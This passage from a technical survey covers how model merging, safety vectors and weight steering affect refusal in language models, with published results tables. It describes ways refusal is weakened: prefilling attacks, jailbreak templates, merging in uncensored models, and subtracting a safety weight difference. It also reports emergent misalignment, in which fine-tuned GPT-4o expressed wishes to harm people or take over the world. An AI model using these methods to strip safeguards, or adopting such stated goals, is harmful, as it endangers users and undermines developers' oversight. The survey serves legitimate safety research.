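where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and H is the curvature of the loss on benign ones. Dividing by the curvature makes the step small wherever the task is sensitive.

Suppose two parameters have curvatures 100 and 1, and g = (1, 1). The step is then (0.01, 1). To first order, it raises the harmful loss by 1.01, while a step of (1, 1) would raise it by 2. But the estimated increase in task loss, ½ΔθᵀHΔθ, is only 0.505 instead of 50.5. In practice, the method estimates the curvature and changes only the LoRA weights. Unlike plain averaging, it requires harmful examples.

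The argument for the method is that fine-tuning leaves the structure of safety intact. As evidence, the published version reports correlations of 0.85 to 0.99 between the losses on individual HEx-PHI examples before and after fine-tuning, including full fine-tuning. But a high correlation is compatible with a complete loss of refusal, because correlation doesn't change when every loss shifts by the same amount. If three losses fell from 8, 9 and 10 to 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be 1, even though the model had become far more likely to produce all three texts.

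The results are better than the argument. After fine-tuning on Dolly, these percentages of 382 AdvBench requests received harmful responses:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | Curvature-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 25.5 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0 | 24.7 | not reported | 1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The repair undid between 8% and 14% of the improvement in loss on Dolly. Scores on math and science questions were close to or higher than those of the original models.

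This study also tested prefilling attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer, here four tokens that don't belong to a refusal, and lets the model continue. ASR was 47.4% for the original, 78.4% after fine-tuning and 63.0% after the repair. The repair therefore removed only half of the harm that fine-tuning added, compared with 93% on plain requests. Much of the restored refusal seems to depend on how the answer begins, so a repaired model can look almost as safe as the original on AdvBench while being considerably easier to attack with prefilling.

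## What happens to refusal when several models are merged

Merging often involves more than two models. A developer might combine an aligned model with one specialist in mathematics and another in code, which replaces the line between two models with a weighted sum. Let θ₀ be the ancestor that all the models share, and τᵢ the weight difference between model i and that ancestor. The merged model is

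θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ.

Setting every λ to 1/n gives the plain average of n models. With a single fine-tuned model, λ is the interpolation coefficient α. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that shared pretraining keeps the models connected. Refusal also depends on whether the models' common ancestor had already had safety training.

### How much of the safety training is left

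Write s for the weight change that safety training makes. If three models all descend from one aligned model, θ₀ is θ_base + s, and their average is

θ_base + s + (τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃)/3.

The safety change sits in the common term and keeps its full size. If the three models descend from the base model instead, and only the first had safety training, the average is

θ_base + (s + τ₂ + τ₃)/3,

which keeps a third of it.

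Neither result determines the refusal rate. In the earlier illustration, a model refuses a request when its margin is positive, and margins have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the base model's mean margin is −2, one safety-trained version has a mean of 4 and another has 7. Both versions refuse practically everything. But adding a third of the first version's change to the base model brings the mean to 0, for a refusal rate of 50%, while adding a third of the second's brings it to 1, for a rate of 84%.

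The same problem arises with an aligned ancestor. Suppose its mean margin is 4 and two of three fine-tunes leave that unchanged. If the third lowers the margin to −2, the averaged model has a margin of 2 and refuses 98% of requests. If the third lowers it to −11, the averaged model has a margin of −1 and refuses 16%. In both cases, the third model hardly ever refuses when tested alone.

Averaging also shrinks changes unique to one model while preserving changes that all the models share. Suppose four fine-tunes each move the weights 3 units in a direction of their own, which carries the new skill, and 1 unit in a common direction that weakens refusal. Their average moves only 0.75 units in each skill direction but a full unit in the common one. Averaging many benign fine-tunes therefore won't protect refusal if they all weaken it in the same way.

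A rough comparison from *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) is consistent with the arithmetic. Plain averages of specialists scored about 0.42 on a group of safety tests when the specialists came from Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.80 when they came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two groups also differ in model size, so the ancestor may not be the only reason for the difference in scores.

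### When only one model learned to refuse

Some merging methods preserve a change that only one model made much better than plain averaging does. TIES first sets the smallest entries of each weight difference to zero. For each parameter, it then finds whether the positive or negative changes have the larger total magnitude and averages only the changes with that sign. If three models changed a parameter by 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1, and TIES trims the 0.1, the merged change is 0.6, compared with 0.17 under plain averaging. DARE-TIES applies DARE's random dropping and rescaling before choosing the signs.

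Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models separately on mathematics, code, instructions, multilingual text and safety, then merged all five. They repeated this with training runs of different lengths, measured relative to the point where each specialist's validation loss was lowest. These are the results for the 4B model:

| Method | Refusal, lowest-loss point | Refusal, five times as long | Mean accuracy, lowest-loss point |
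|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25.5% | 6.0% | 48.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 42.0% | 44.0% | 58.2% |
| TIES | 53.5% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| DARE-TIES | 53.5% | 61.5% | 51.5% |

The refusal rates are for harmful requests from HarmBench and are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 requests and a margin of error of about 7 points for rates near 50%. In the plain average, the safety specialist's change has a weight of only one fifth. Task arithmetic multiplies every change by the same factor, here 0.5, 1 or 1.5, so it can keep far more of each. The 0.8B and 2B models also refused least after plain averaging, but no method got the 0.8B model above 24%.

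Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that refusal is a localised change, and that trimming preserves it while removing noise from the other specialists. That is plausible, but they don't report how often the starting model or the safety specialist refused, so it's unclear how much of the specialist's refusal any method kept. They also didn't test harmless requests. The loss barrier between pairs of specialists stayed below 0.35 even after the longest training, while refusal in the plain average nearly disappeared.

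Selecting models for the merge by accuracy can reduce refusal further. Greedy soup adds a specialist only if it improves the merged model's validation score, so it leaves out a safety specialist that doesn't improve that score. Its 4B merge refused 23.0% of requests at the lowest-loss point and 7.0% after the longest training.

### One misaligned ingredient

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, that merging can spread misalignment. They merged Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH-2-7B, which specializes in science and mathematics, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, which specializes in biomedicine. They used Llama Guard 2 to classify the safety of responses to 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails. Each cell gives the percentage of safe responses, then accuracy in the specialist's field.

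| Model | Mistral and MAmmoTH | Llama-3 and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 91.5 / 49.6 | 97.9 / 68.9 |
| Specialist | 64.8 / 53.1 | 48.3 / 71.8 |
| SLERP, grid search | 75.1 / 53.7 | 82.3 / 74.1 |
| TIES, grid search | 72.7 / 53.7 | 89.3 / 74.1 |
| TIES, fitted to domain data | 61.6 / 52.0 | 79.8 / 73.2 |
| TIES, fitted to domain and safety data | 78.1 / 54.2 | 96.0 / 73.6 |

The damage from merging in an unsafe model varies a lot, despite the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". With weights from a grid search, the TIES merge of the Mistral pair is somewhat less safe than the mean of the two models merged (78.2%), while the Llama merge is much safer than the mean for its pair (73.1%). Hammoud and colleagues selected the grid-search merges for accuracy alone, so other weights might have given a safer model with only a small loss of accuracy.

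The worst results came from an evolutionary search, which tries many sets of weights and keeps refining the best ones. When the search used only domain questions, the Mistral merge was less safe than either of its two source models. The effect was larger with three source models. Mistral gave safe responses to 91.6% of prompts, WizardMath to 80.0% and MAmmoTH to 65.0%, while their TIES merge did so for 49.1%.

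The choice of reference model may help to explain this. Hammoud and colleagues measured each specialist's change from the instruction-tuned model. If a specialist with skill change k was in fact trained from the base model, that difference is k − s, which includes the reverse of the safety training. Adding two such differences to the aligned model gives

θ_base + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)s + λ₁k₁ + λ₂k₂.

With both weights at 0.6, the coefficient of s is −0.2, so the merge lies on the far side of the base model from the aligned one. A merge could in this way become less safe than any of the models combined in it, although TIES would change the exact numbers.

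Their remedy is to include safety in the search. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, the models to be merged answer them, and Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals. The specialists write and answer questions in their own fields. They then search for weights that make both the refusals and the domain answers likely, using 1,000 examples of each. For the Llama pair, this raised the share of safe responses from 79.8% to 96.0% without lowering accuracy.

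Part of that gain came from a weak comparison. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the synthetic questions with real ones, the search without safety data reached 89.7%, compared with 96.2% for the search with it. For the three-model TIES merge, adding safety data gave 76.6%, almost the same as the grid search's 76.5%. With two models, the search mostly chooses how much weight to give the specialist, so it can't find a safe and capable merge if none of those weights produces one. The best Mistral merge was still 13 points less safe than Mistral itself.

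Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, separate the effect of merging in a benign model from that of merging in an uncensored one. They merged each kind into three aligned ancestors, using four methods and five weights, and counted an attack as successful only if two judges both marked the response unsafe. Adding an uncensored version to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gradually raised the attack success rate (ASR) along the line between the two models, from 20% to 26% at a weight of 0.2 and 46% at 0.6, with a maximum of 61% across the range. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ASR rose from 17% to as much as 54%.

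A mathematics fine-tune lowered ASR on both of these ancestors, but the researchers traced most of the drop to how copyright requests were scored. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which already had an ASR of 48%, merging either ingredient raised it to between 51% and 65%. ASR differed by at most 3.5 points across the four methods, so the ingredient and the ancestor mattered far more than the method. This doesn't contradict the large differences between methods that Kozodoi and colleagues found, because they merged five models and only one carried the safety change.

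### Adding alignment to a specialist

A specialist trained directly from a base model may never have learned to refuse. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, propose a method for this case called MergeAlign. It adds two complete changes to the base model, one from domain training and one from general alignment:

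θ = θ_base + τ_domain + τ_alignment.

Both weights are 1, so the method adds the whole alignment change to the specialist. It therefore doesn't pass through the middle of the line between the specialist and the aligned model.

The experiments used medical and financial versions of Llama-3-8B, and the alignment change came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives average accuracy in the field, then the percentage of safe responses on BeaverTails.

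| Model | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 51.6 / 70.9 | 68.9 / 70.9 |
| Specialist | 61.4 / 67.8 | 74.5 / 79.7 |
| Aligned | 58.1 / 99.3 | 70.8 / 99.3 |
| SLERP | 62.2 / 95.5 | 73.2 / 96.3 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 / 99.7 | 74.1 / 99.7 |

On a second set of prompts, written by people trying to provoke harmful answers, the medical specialist responded safely to 29.7% and the merge to 98.3%. Training the medical specialist for safety on 7,000 preference examples worked less well, reaching 89.6% on BeaverTails when all the weights were updated, although this compares a small training run with all of Meta's alignment work.

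The average accuracies hide some losses. On a test of finding names in financial text, the merge scored 58.2%, compared with 63.6% for the specialist and 72.8% for the base model. A large gain in classifying the sentiment of financial phrases offset this loss.

Thakkar and colleagues attribute SLERP's lower safety to interference from interpolating all the parameters. A simpler explanation is that their SLERP setting gave alignment less weight than MergeAlign did. It gave the aligned model a weight of 1 in the first and last layers and 0 in the middle ones, or about half on average, while MergeAlign used the full alignment change everywhere. When they reduced MergeAlign's weights below 1, its results got worse too.

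MergeAlign also made Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made Qwen-2.5-Math-7B worse at both safety and mathematics. The alignment change was learned on the base model's weights, and it may not work after long specialist training has altered them. Dropping half of each change with DARE helped somewhat but didn't fix the mathematics model.

### Refusal survives and harm grading collapses

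Safety can involve several skills, and merging may keep one and lose another. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, made two full fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT and merged them with equal weights. They trained one on about 9,000 examples from CARES to grade medical prompts on four levels of harm, and the other on about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak to refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks.

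They later repeated the merges with a refusal model trained on only 9,000 examples. All numbers in the table are percentages. In each pair, the first comes from the full data and the second from the matched data.

| Model | Harm levels correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 / 0.4 | 88.0 / 77.0 | 73.8 / 69.1 |
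| Linear | 12.7 / 10.5 | 81.1 / 58.8 | 81.0 / 81.9 |
| SLERP | 12.9 / 10.5 | 81.2 / 58.8 | 80.5 / 81.9 |
| TIES | 0.6 / 0.4 | 82.2 / 69.2 | 74.3 / 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 / 20.0 | 85.3 / 29.2 | 72.9 / 92.4 |

With the full data, every merged model refused 81–85% of jailbreaks, while grading accuracy fell from 77.0% to at most 12.9%. SLERP and linear averaging again gave nearly the same model.

The weight changes from the two fine-tunes were nearly at right angles, not opposed, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. The refusal change was larger, with a length of 0.84–1.41 per layer, compared with 0.20–0.35 for grading. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the larger change overwhelmed the smaller one. This makes good sense for TIES, which favours large entries by design and resolved 73.5% of the sign conflicts in favour of the refusal change.

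For linear averaging, the explanation is less complete. The average contains half of each change, however large the other one is. Grading may need more than half of its change, while refusal needs less. Testing Gemma with half of the grading change and no refusal change would settle this, because if that model also graded badly, the refusal change would not be the cause.

The matched-data run only partly supports the size explanation. It cut the share of large weight changes in the refusal model about fortyfold, yet grading stayed at 10.5% or less under three of the methods and rose only under DARE-TIES, to 20.0%. But the DARE-TIES merge had lost most of both skills: it refused 29.2% of jailbreaks and answered 92.4% of harmless requests, almost exactly like the original Gemma. The matched refusal model was also weaker before merging. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest rescaling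 the full-data changes to equal length, which would be a cleaner test.

The merges also probably still recognised harm. Guessing among four levels would give about 25%, and nearly all the low scores are far below that, including the original Gemma's 0.3%, so these models were probably not giving valid grades. A merge that refuses a dangerous medical prompt instead of grading it scores zero, even if its hidden states still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, as Cao and colleagues found in other fine-tuned models. Similarly, the grading model may answer jailbreaks with a grade, so its 0.8% refusal rate doesn't mean that it helps with the other 99.2%.

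A search identified the attention heads that each model needs. After linear averaging, 82% of the heads needed only for refusal were still necessary, compared with 43% of those needed only for grading. DARE-TIES reversed this pattern but still refused more than any other merge, so the share of heads that remain necessary doesn't predict which skill the merged model keeps.

### Keeping changes apart

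Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, try to prevent interference by giving each skill its own weights. For each task, they multiply every weight by its gradient on example questions and answers to estimate how much the task depends on that weight. They select the weights that score highly in both the base and the fine-tuned model. If the same weight is selected for two tasks, the method leaves it out of both changes. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, then accuracy on GSM8K. The Llama merges also include a code specialist.

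| Model | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 21.5 / 81.1 | 54.8 / 50.2 |
| Mathematics specialist | 42.0 / 79.0 | 46.0 / 75.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0 / 13.1 | 55.8 / 60.9 |
| TIES | 41.3 / 53.0 | 62.0 / 59.2 |
| LED-Merging | 20.8 / 52.4 | 16.0 / 50.3 |

LED-Merging has the lowest ASR in both columns, but it preserves little mathematical skill. On GSM8K, the Llama merge scores almost 30 points below the Instruct model, which was already as good as the specialist. The Mistral merge keeps almost none of the specialist's advantage. Without the step that separates the tasks, the Mistral merge scored 72.9% on GSM8K but its ASR rose to 63.0%, so this step restored safety but also removed the new skill.

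The Mistral merge's ASR of 16.0% is far below that of either model it combines, so the method did more than preserve existing safety. It may have made the model refuse more, or made it worse at answering. Ma, Liu and colleagues left out safety scores for some merges made with other methods, because those merges could no longer follow instructions and so looked safe without being useful. They didn't measure over-refusal for their own merges.

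Another option is to train one model on all the data instead of merging several. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used DPO to train five versions each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on different preference data, then compared merges of each set of five with single models trained on mixtures of the same data. Their merging method, RESM, splits each weight change into singular directions, reweights them and reduces the overlap between models before adding the changes together.

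By their overall score, RESM improved Llama-3 by 15.0% and the best data mixture improved it by 10.2%. The harmlessness part of that score averages SaladBench, which measures safe responses, with OR-Bench, which measures whether a model answers harmless requests that look risky:

| Llama-3-8B | SaladBench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Plain average | 91.7 | 41.5 |
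| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 |

RESM's higher harmlessness score therefore comes entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests. It became slightly worse at refusing harmful ones, though that may be a good trade. The data mixture was also slightly more helpful, and RESM was more honest. On Mistral, RESM raised the scores on both harmlessness tests, from 78.1 to 84.3 and from 74.7 to 80.3, and beat the best mixture on each. All the merged models were derived from an aligned model, so these results are weak evidence about merges in which only one model can refuse.

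### Testing the merged model

Researchers have also deliberately built models that are safe on their own but become unsafe once merged, so testing each model separately can't show that the merged model is safe. The merged model needs its own tests, and testing it only with plain harmful requests may not be enough.

Ma, Shi and colleagues compared merges of a mathematics fine-tune into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At a weight of 0.6, both looked safe on 50 plain requests, with attack success rates (ASRs) of 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. Under an automated attack that searches for text to add to the prompt, the rates were 28% and 12%. With a set of public jailbreak templates, merges of this kind had ASRs of 66–76% for Qwen and 22–24% for Llama.

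Merging didn't necessarily create this weakness. The unmerged Qwen model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 48% under the automated attack, higher than any of its mathematics merges. Gemma-2-9B had the safest merge on plain requests, with an ASR of 2%, but jailbreak templates raised this to 60%, compared with 64% for the original model under the same templates.

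## Steering a model by adding a weight difference

Interpolation and extrapolation can only reach models on the line through two endpoints. Adding the difference between two models to a third one leads off that line. Call the pair A and B and the third model C. The new model is

θ = θ_C + γ (θ_A − θ_B)

where γ is the strength of the change. As γ varies, the model moves along a line that passes through C and runs parallel to the line between A and B. If θ_B = (2, −1), θ_A = (4, 3) and θ_C = (5, 0), the difference is (2, 4), and a strength of 0.5 gives (6, 2). No weighted average of A and B gives that model. MergeAlign worked this way when it added Llama-3's alignment change to a medical specialist. In ExPO, C is one of the pair, so the result stays on the original line.

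Ilharco and colleagues developed this arithmetic in 2023 for task vectors, the weight changes made by single fine-tunes. Adding a task vector τ to another model should give it the new skill, and subtracting it should remove the skill. For small changes, a model's score R behaves as

R(θ + γτ) ≈ R(θ) + γ ∇R · τ + ½γ² τᵀHτ

where H is the curvature of the score. The middle term changes sign with γ but the last one doesn't, so addition and subtraction are mirror images only while γ is small.

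*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) reports a large asymmetry between subtracting and adding a task vector in a robot policy, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. Subtracting the vector from a fine-tuned policy lowered success on that task to 0% and left a control task at 100%. Adding the same vector left the task at 50% and the control at 90%. The effect of adding vectors also depended on the starting policy. The average of two task vectors gave 90% and 100% success when added to the fine-tuned policy but failed completely when added to the base policy, where a single vector worked.

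### Restoring refusal with a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, use a weight difference to restore safety to fine-tuned models. Their method, RESTA, adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned weights. To compute the vector, they make an unsafe model by fine-tuning the aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtract the unsafe model's weights from the aligned model's. They don't subtract the base model's weights because that difference would also contain everything the aligned model learned about being helpful.

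The repaired model is

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + γ (θ_aligned − θ_unsafe).

Averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with the original model's weights shrinks every change that fine-tuning made, including those behind the new skill. RESTA keeps the fine-tuning changes in full and adds a correction to them.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout. They measured unsafe answers with CatQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Each cell gives the percentages for the original, fine-tuned and repaired models. The task scores come from a different benchmark for each dataset.

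| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe, LoRA | Task score, LoRA | Unsafe, all weights | Task score, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.2 / 36.0 / 15.0 | 61.4 / 65.0 / 64.2 | 2.2 / 28.9 / 7.1 | 61.4 / 65.8 / 65.8 |
| Hindi | 2.2 / 21.2 / 6.2 | 35.6 / 41.5 / 40.6 | 2.2 / 8.0 / 1.3 | 35.6 / 43.2 / 43.0 |
| English | 2.2 / 33.2 / 13.5 | 87.0 / 90.0 / 89.0 | 2.2 / 34.0 / 9.4 | 87.0 / 90.0 / 90.0 |
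| Code | 2.2 / 46.4 / 20.9 | 11.6 / 15.9 / 14.6 | 2.2 / 27.0 / 3.9 | 11.6 / 18.3 / 17.7 |
| Math | 2.2 / 31.1 / 10.5 | 22.7 / 26.4 / 26.4 | 2.2 / 12.9 / 1.8 | 22.7 / 31.4 / 31.8 |

On average, the repair removed 65% of the unsafe answers added by LoRA and 87% of those added by full fine-tuning, with little loss in task performance. Randomly dropping 30% of the fine-tuning change first, as DARE does, made only a small difference. For the Chinese model, Bhardwaj and colleagues also varied γ. Safety rose to about the original model's level by γ = 1, while the task score stayed close to the fine-tuned model's.

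The 100 harmful questions came from CatQA itself, so this test favors the method. But the repair also worked on HarmfulQA, whose topics don't overlap with CatQA's. It reduced the LoRA-tuned model's unsafe answers from 18.2% to 5.9%, compared with 1.5% for the original model. It worked less well on a Chinese translation of CatQA, where unsafe answers fell from 55.1% to 37.8%, compared with 15.3% for the original model.

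Bhardwaj and colleagues explain the method by splitting the fine-tuning change into a useful part and a step of size λ backwards along the safety vector. Adding γ times the vector reduces the backward step to λ − γ, which is zero when γ equals λ. The results don't establish this explanation. If fine-tuning lowered a model's refusal margin by 3 through some unrelated change, a safety vector that raises the margin by 3 would restore refusal just as well. In that case, the vector might also raise the refusal margin of harmless requests that fine-tuning never affected, but Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal.

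### Two opposite fine-tunes

Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger introduced in 2025, builds its direction from two small fine-tunes of the same model. One trains the model towards a behavior and the other towards its opposite. The steered model is

θ = θ₀ + γ (θ⁺ − θ⁻).

The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever both fine-tunes learned. If θ⁺ = θ₀ + c + b and θ⁻ = θ₀ + c − b, where c is a shared change such as a new answer format, then θ⁺ − θ⁻ = 2b.

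Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, tested the method on refusal. For each of five categories of harm, they trained one copy of a model to refuse harmful prompts and another to comply with the same prompts, then added the difference to the original. They tested each result on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. This is how Gemma-3-4B-IT changed as the strength rose, with the percentage of harmful prompts refused followed by the percentage of harmless ones:

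| Strength γ | Crime | Hate | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.8 / 0.4 | 64.6 / 0.4 | 4.6 / 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 59.4 / 1.0 | 78.0 / 0.6 | 13.4 / 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 83.6 / 2.2 | 86.4 / 1.0 | 47.2 / 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 96.0 / 7.8 | 92.4 / 1.4 | 89.0 / 40.2 |
| 2.0 | 99.2 / 42.0 | 96.8 / 4.2 | 99.0 / 89.2 |
| 2.5 | not tested | 98.6 / 23.8 | 99.8 / 96.8 |

Over-refusal on health prompts jumps from 4.2% to 40.2% in one step. Kasliwal and colleagues call this a cliff and conclude that the method has no good setting in between. Their steps are too coarse to show that. Under the earlier illustration, with a standard deviation of 1, the health column corresponds to these mean refusal margins:

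| Strength γ | Harmful | Harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.7 | −2.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | −1.1 | −2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | −0.1 | −1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Both margins rise fairly steadily, in what looks like a smooth S-curve sampled at a few points. Adding the weight difference helps the model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones up to a strength of about 1, but beyond that it mostly makes the model refuse everything.

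Kasliwal and colleagues' own method, C-ΔΘ, makes the same kind of change, but only to weights that seem to matter for refusal, typically fewer than 5% of the model's weights. They find these weights by measuring which parts of the model most affect whether it refuses or complies. On the health prompts, the model edited this way refused 52.2% of harmful and 9.6% of harmless prompts. Interpolating between the margins in the table suggests that with plain weight steering at strength 1.1, it would refuse about 57% and 8%, so selecting the weights may not have helped in this case.

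It helped much more on Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the methods on crime prompts, again listing refusals of harmful prompts first. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states while it runs, and the conditional version adds it only when a detector flags the prompt. The third method is weight steering restricted to the MLP output matrices.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
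|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.2 / 1.2 | 34.8 / 0.4 |
| Activation steering | 84.6 / 25.0 | 90.2 / 68.0 |
| Conditional activation steering | 81.8 / 1.8 | 78.4 / 19.4 |
| Weight steering, MLP outputs | 86.0 / 15.4 | 83.0 / 3.0 |
| C-ΔΘ | 83.6 / 2.6 | 90.8 / 2.8 |

The weight methods were clearly more selective than plain activation steering. However, Kasliwal and colleagues chose activation strengths that gave high refusal, and a lower strength would probably have caused fewer unnecessary refusals. Conditional activation steering did about as well as C-ΔΘ on Llama. All these results come from a single random seed.

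Fine-tuning on refusals alone, without the opposite fine-tune, made models refuse 93–100% of harmful prompts but also 19–99% of harmless ones. Kasliwal and colleagues tested this single fine-tune only at full strength, so the results don't rule out a better trade-off at lower strength. Interpolating between the original model and the refusal-trained one would adjust the strength, although they say the single fine-tune has no strength setting.

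C-ΔΘ had modest side effects on other abilities. MMLU scores for the two models in the table stayed within 1.5 points of the original. IFEval scores for instruction-following fell more in some cases, from 73.9% to 65.4% when Llama was modified to refuse sexual content. The method also improved resistance to jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. After the weight change for refusing crime-related requests, Llama refused 83.8% of WildJailbreak prompts, up from 32.0%.

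Subtracting the same difference would weaken refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues therefore plan to release the safer checkpoints openly but vet anyone who asks for the weight differences. Vetting gives little protection because the original models are public. Subtracting an original from its safer version recovers γ(θ⁺ − θ⁻), and the nonzero entries show which weights the method selected.

### Weight changes as activation shifts

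Adding a weight difference and adding a vector to the hidden states both shift a layer's output. As in Jain and colleagues' model, a weight change γΔW shifts the output by γΔWh for an input h, so the shift can be large for harmful prompts and close to zero for harmless ones. Activation steering adds the same shift, γv, for every prompt. This difference may partly explain why weight steering caused fewer unnecessary refusals than plain activation steering.

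Within one layer, the shift from a weight change is exactly proportional to γ, but later layers transform it in ways that aren't linear. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn weight changes into steering vectors by taking the derivative of a hidden state with respect to the strength γ, at γ = 0. The remaining error is at most

½ · (largest curvature between 0 and γ) · γ²,

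so doubling the strength can quadruple the error. This derivative still depends on the prompt. To get one vector for all prompts, Kunda and colleagues average it over a dataset, which adds an error of its own. If a weight change shifts harmful prompts by 2u and leaves harmless ones alone, the average over equal numbers of both is u, which is too small for the harmful prompts and too large for the harmless ones. This error shrinks in proportion to γ, as does the intended effect, so a weaker setting doesn't make the vector any more selective.

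Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out where in a layer a shift should go to imitate fine-tuning. The MLP in most current models computes

W_d [φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)]

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A small shift in h and small changes to W_g and W_u have effects of the same form. But fine-tuning can also change W_d, and a shift before the MLP has no matching term. Even the matching terms agree only in form, because one shift in h would have to reproduce the changes to W_g and W_u at the same time.

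A shift added after the MLP can account for the change in W_d, but it misses the part of fine-tuning's effect on attention that reaches the next layer through the skip connection around the MLP. Adila and colleagues therefore add the shift after the skip connection rejoins the MLP output. Adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original hidden states at that point reproduces fine-tuning exactly, by definition. The practical question is how simple a function can approximate that difference.

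*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* reports that functions of the hidden state, trained with 0.04% of the model's parameters, came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average. (The ICML abstract gives 0.4–1.5%.) Because these functions depend on the hidden state, the result doesn't show that a fixed steering vector can replace fine-tuning.

If a block outputs x + F(x), where F is the MLP, fine-tuning the MLP changes F(x) but not x. A linear shift after the block acts on the sum, so it can't easily treat x and F(x) differently. Training the MLP and the shift together beat training either one alone by up to 3.8%.

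### Scaling a change towards bad behavior

Adding a weight difference can also make a model worse. In the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, answered unrelated questions by saying it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Multiplying the weight change from such a fine-tune by a strength between 0 and 1, then adding it to the aligned model's weights, gives a model on the line from the aligned model to the misaligned one.

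Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured something close to this. They trained changes to a single layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for several traits, including psychopathy and power-seeking, and varied the strength. For each question they took one answer that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and computed

preference = log [P(answer with trait) / P(answer without trait)].

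Preference typically rose linearly at first, then levelled off. The shape was similar for LoRA, direct weight changes and steering vectors.

As with refusal margins, a steady rise in preference can look like a sudden change in behavior. If preference rises in a straight line from −6 to 6, the share of answers with the trait, counting only the two being compared, goes from 4.7% at a strength of 0.25 to 95.3% at 0.75. If preference rose only to −2, the share would stay below 12%.

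Xu and colleagues also measured utility, which is based on the total probability of the two answers. It was highest near a strength of zero and fell in both directions. They interpret the fall as a loss of coherence, though the total also drops if probability shifts to a third, equally sensible answer. If coherence does fall, the rate of emergent misalignment could peak at a moderate strength, because the usual definition counts a response only if a judge finds it both misaligned and coherent.

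### Scaling down or stopping early

A developer who finds that a fine-tune has caused emergent misalignment can scale down the finished weight change or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied earlier checkpoints in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code and trained a control version of each on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about being betrayed by someone they trusted, and a judge scored each completion's alignment from 0 to 10.

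Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned than their controls with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 training steps and then grew sharply. For each affected run, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint that wasn't significantly worse than its control:

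| Model | Last safe step, of 40 | Share of the coding task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, two seeds | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 36 | 99% |
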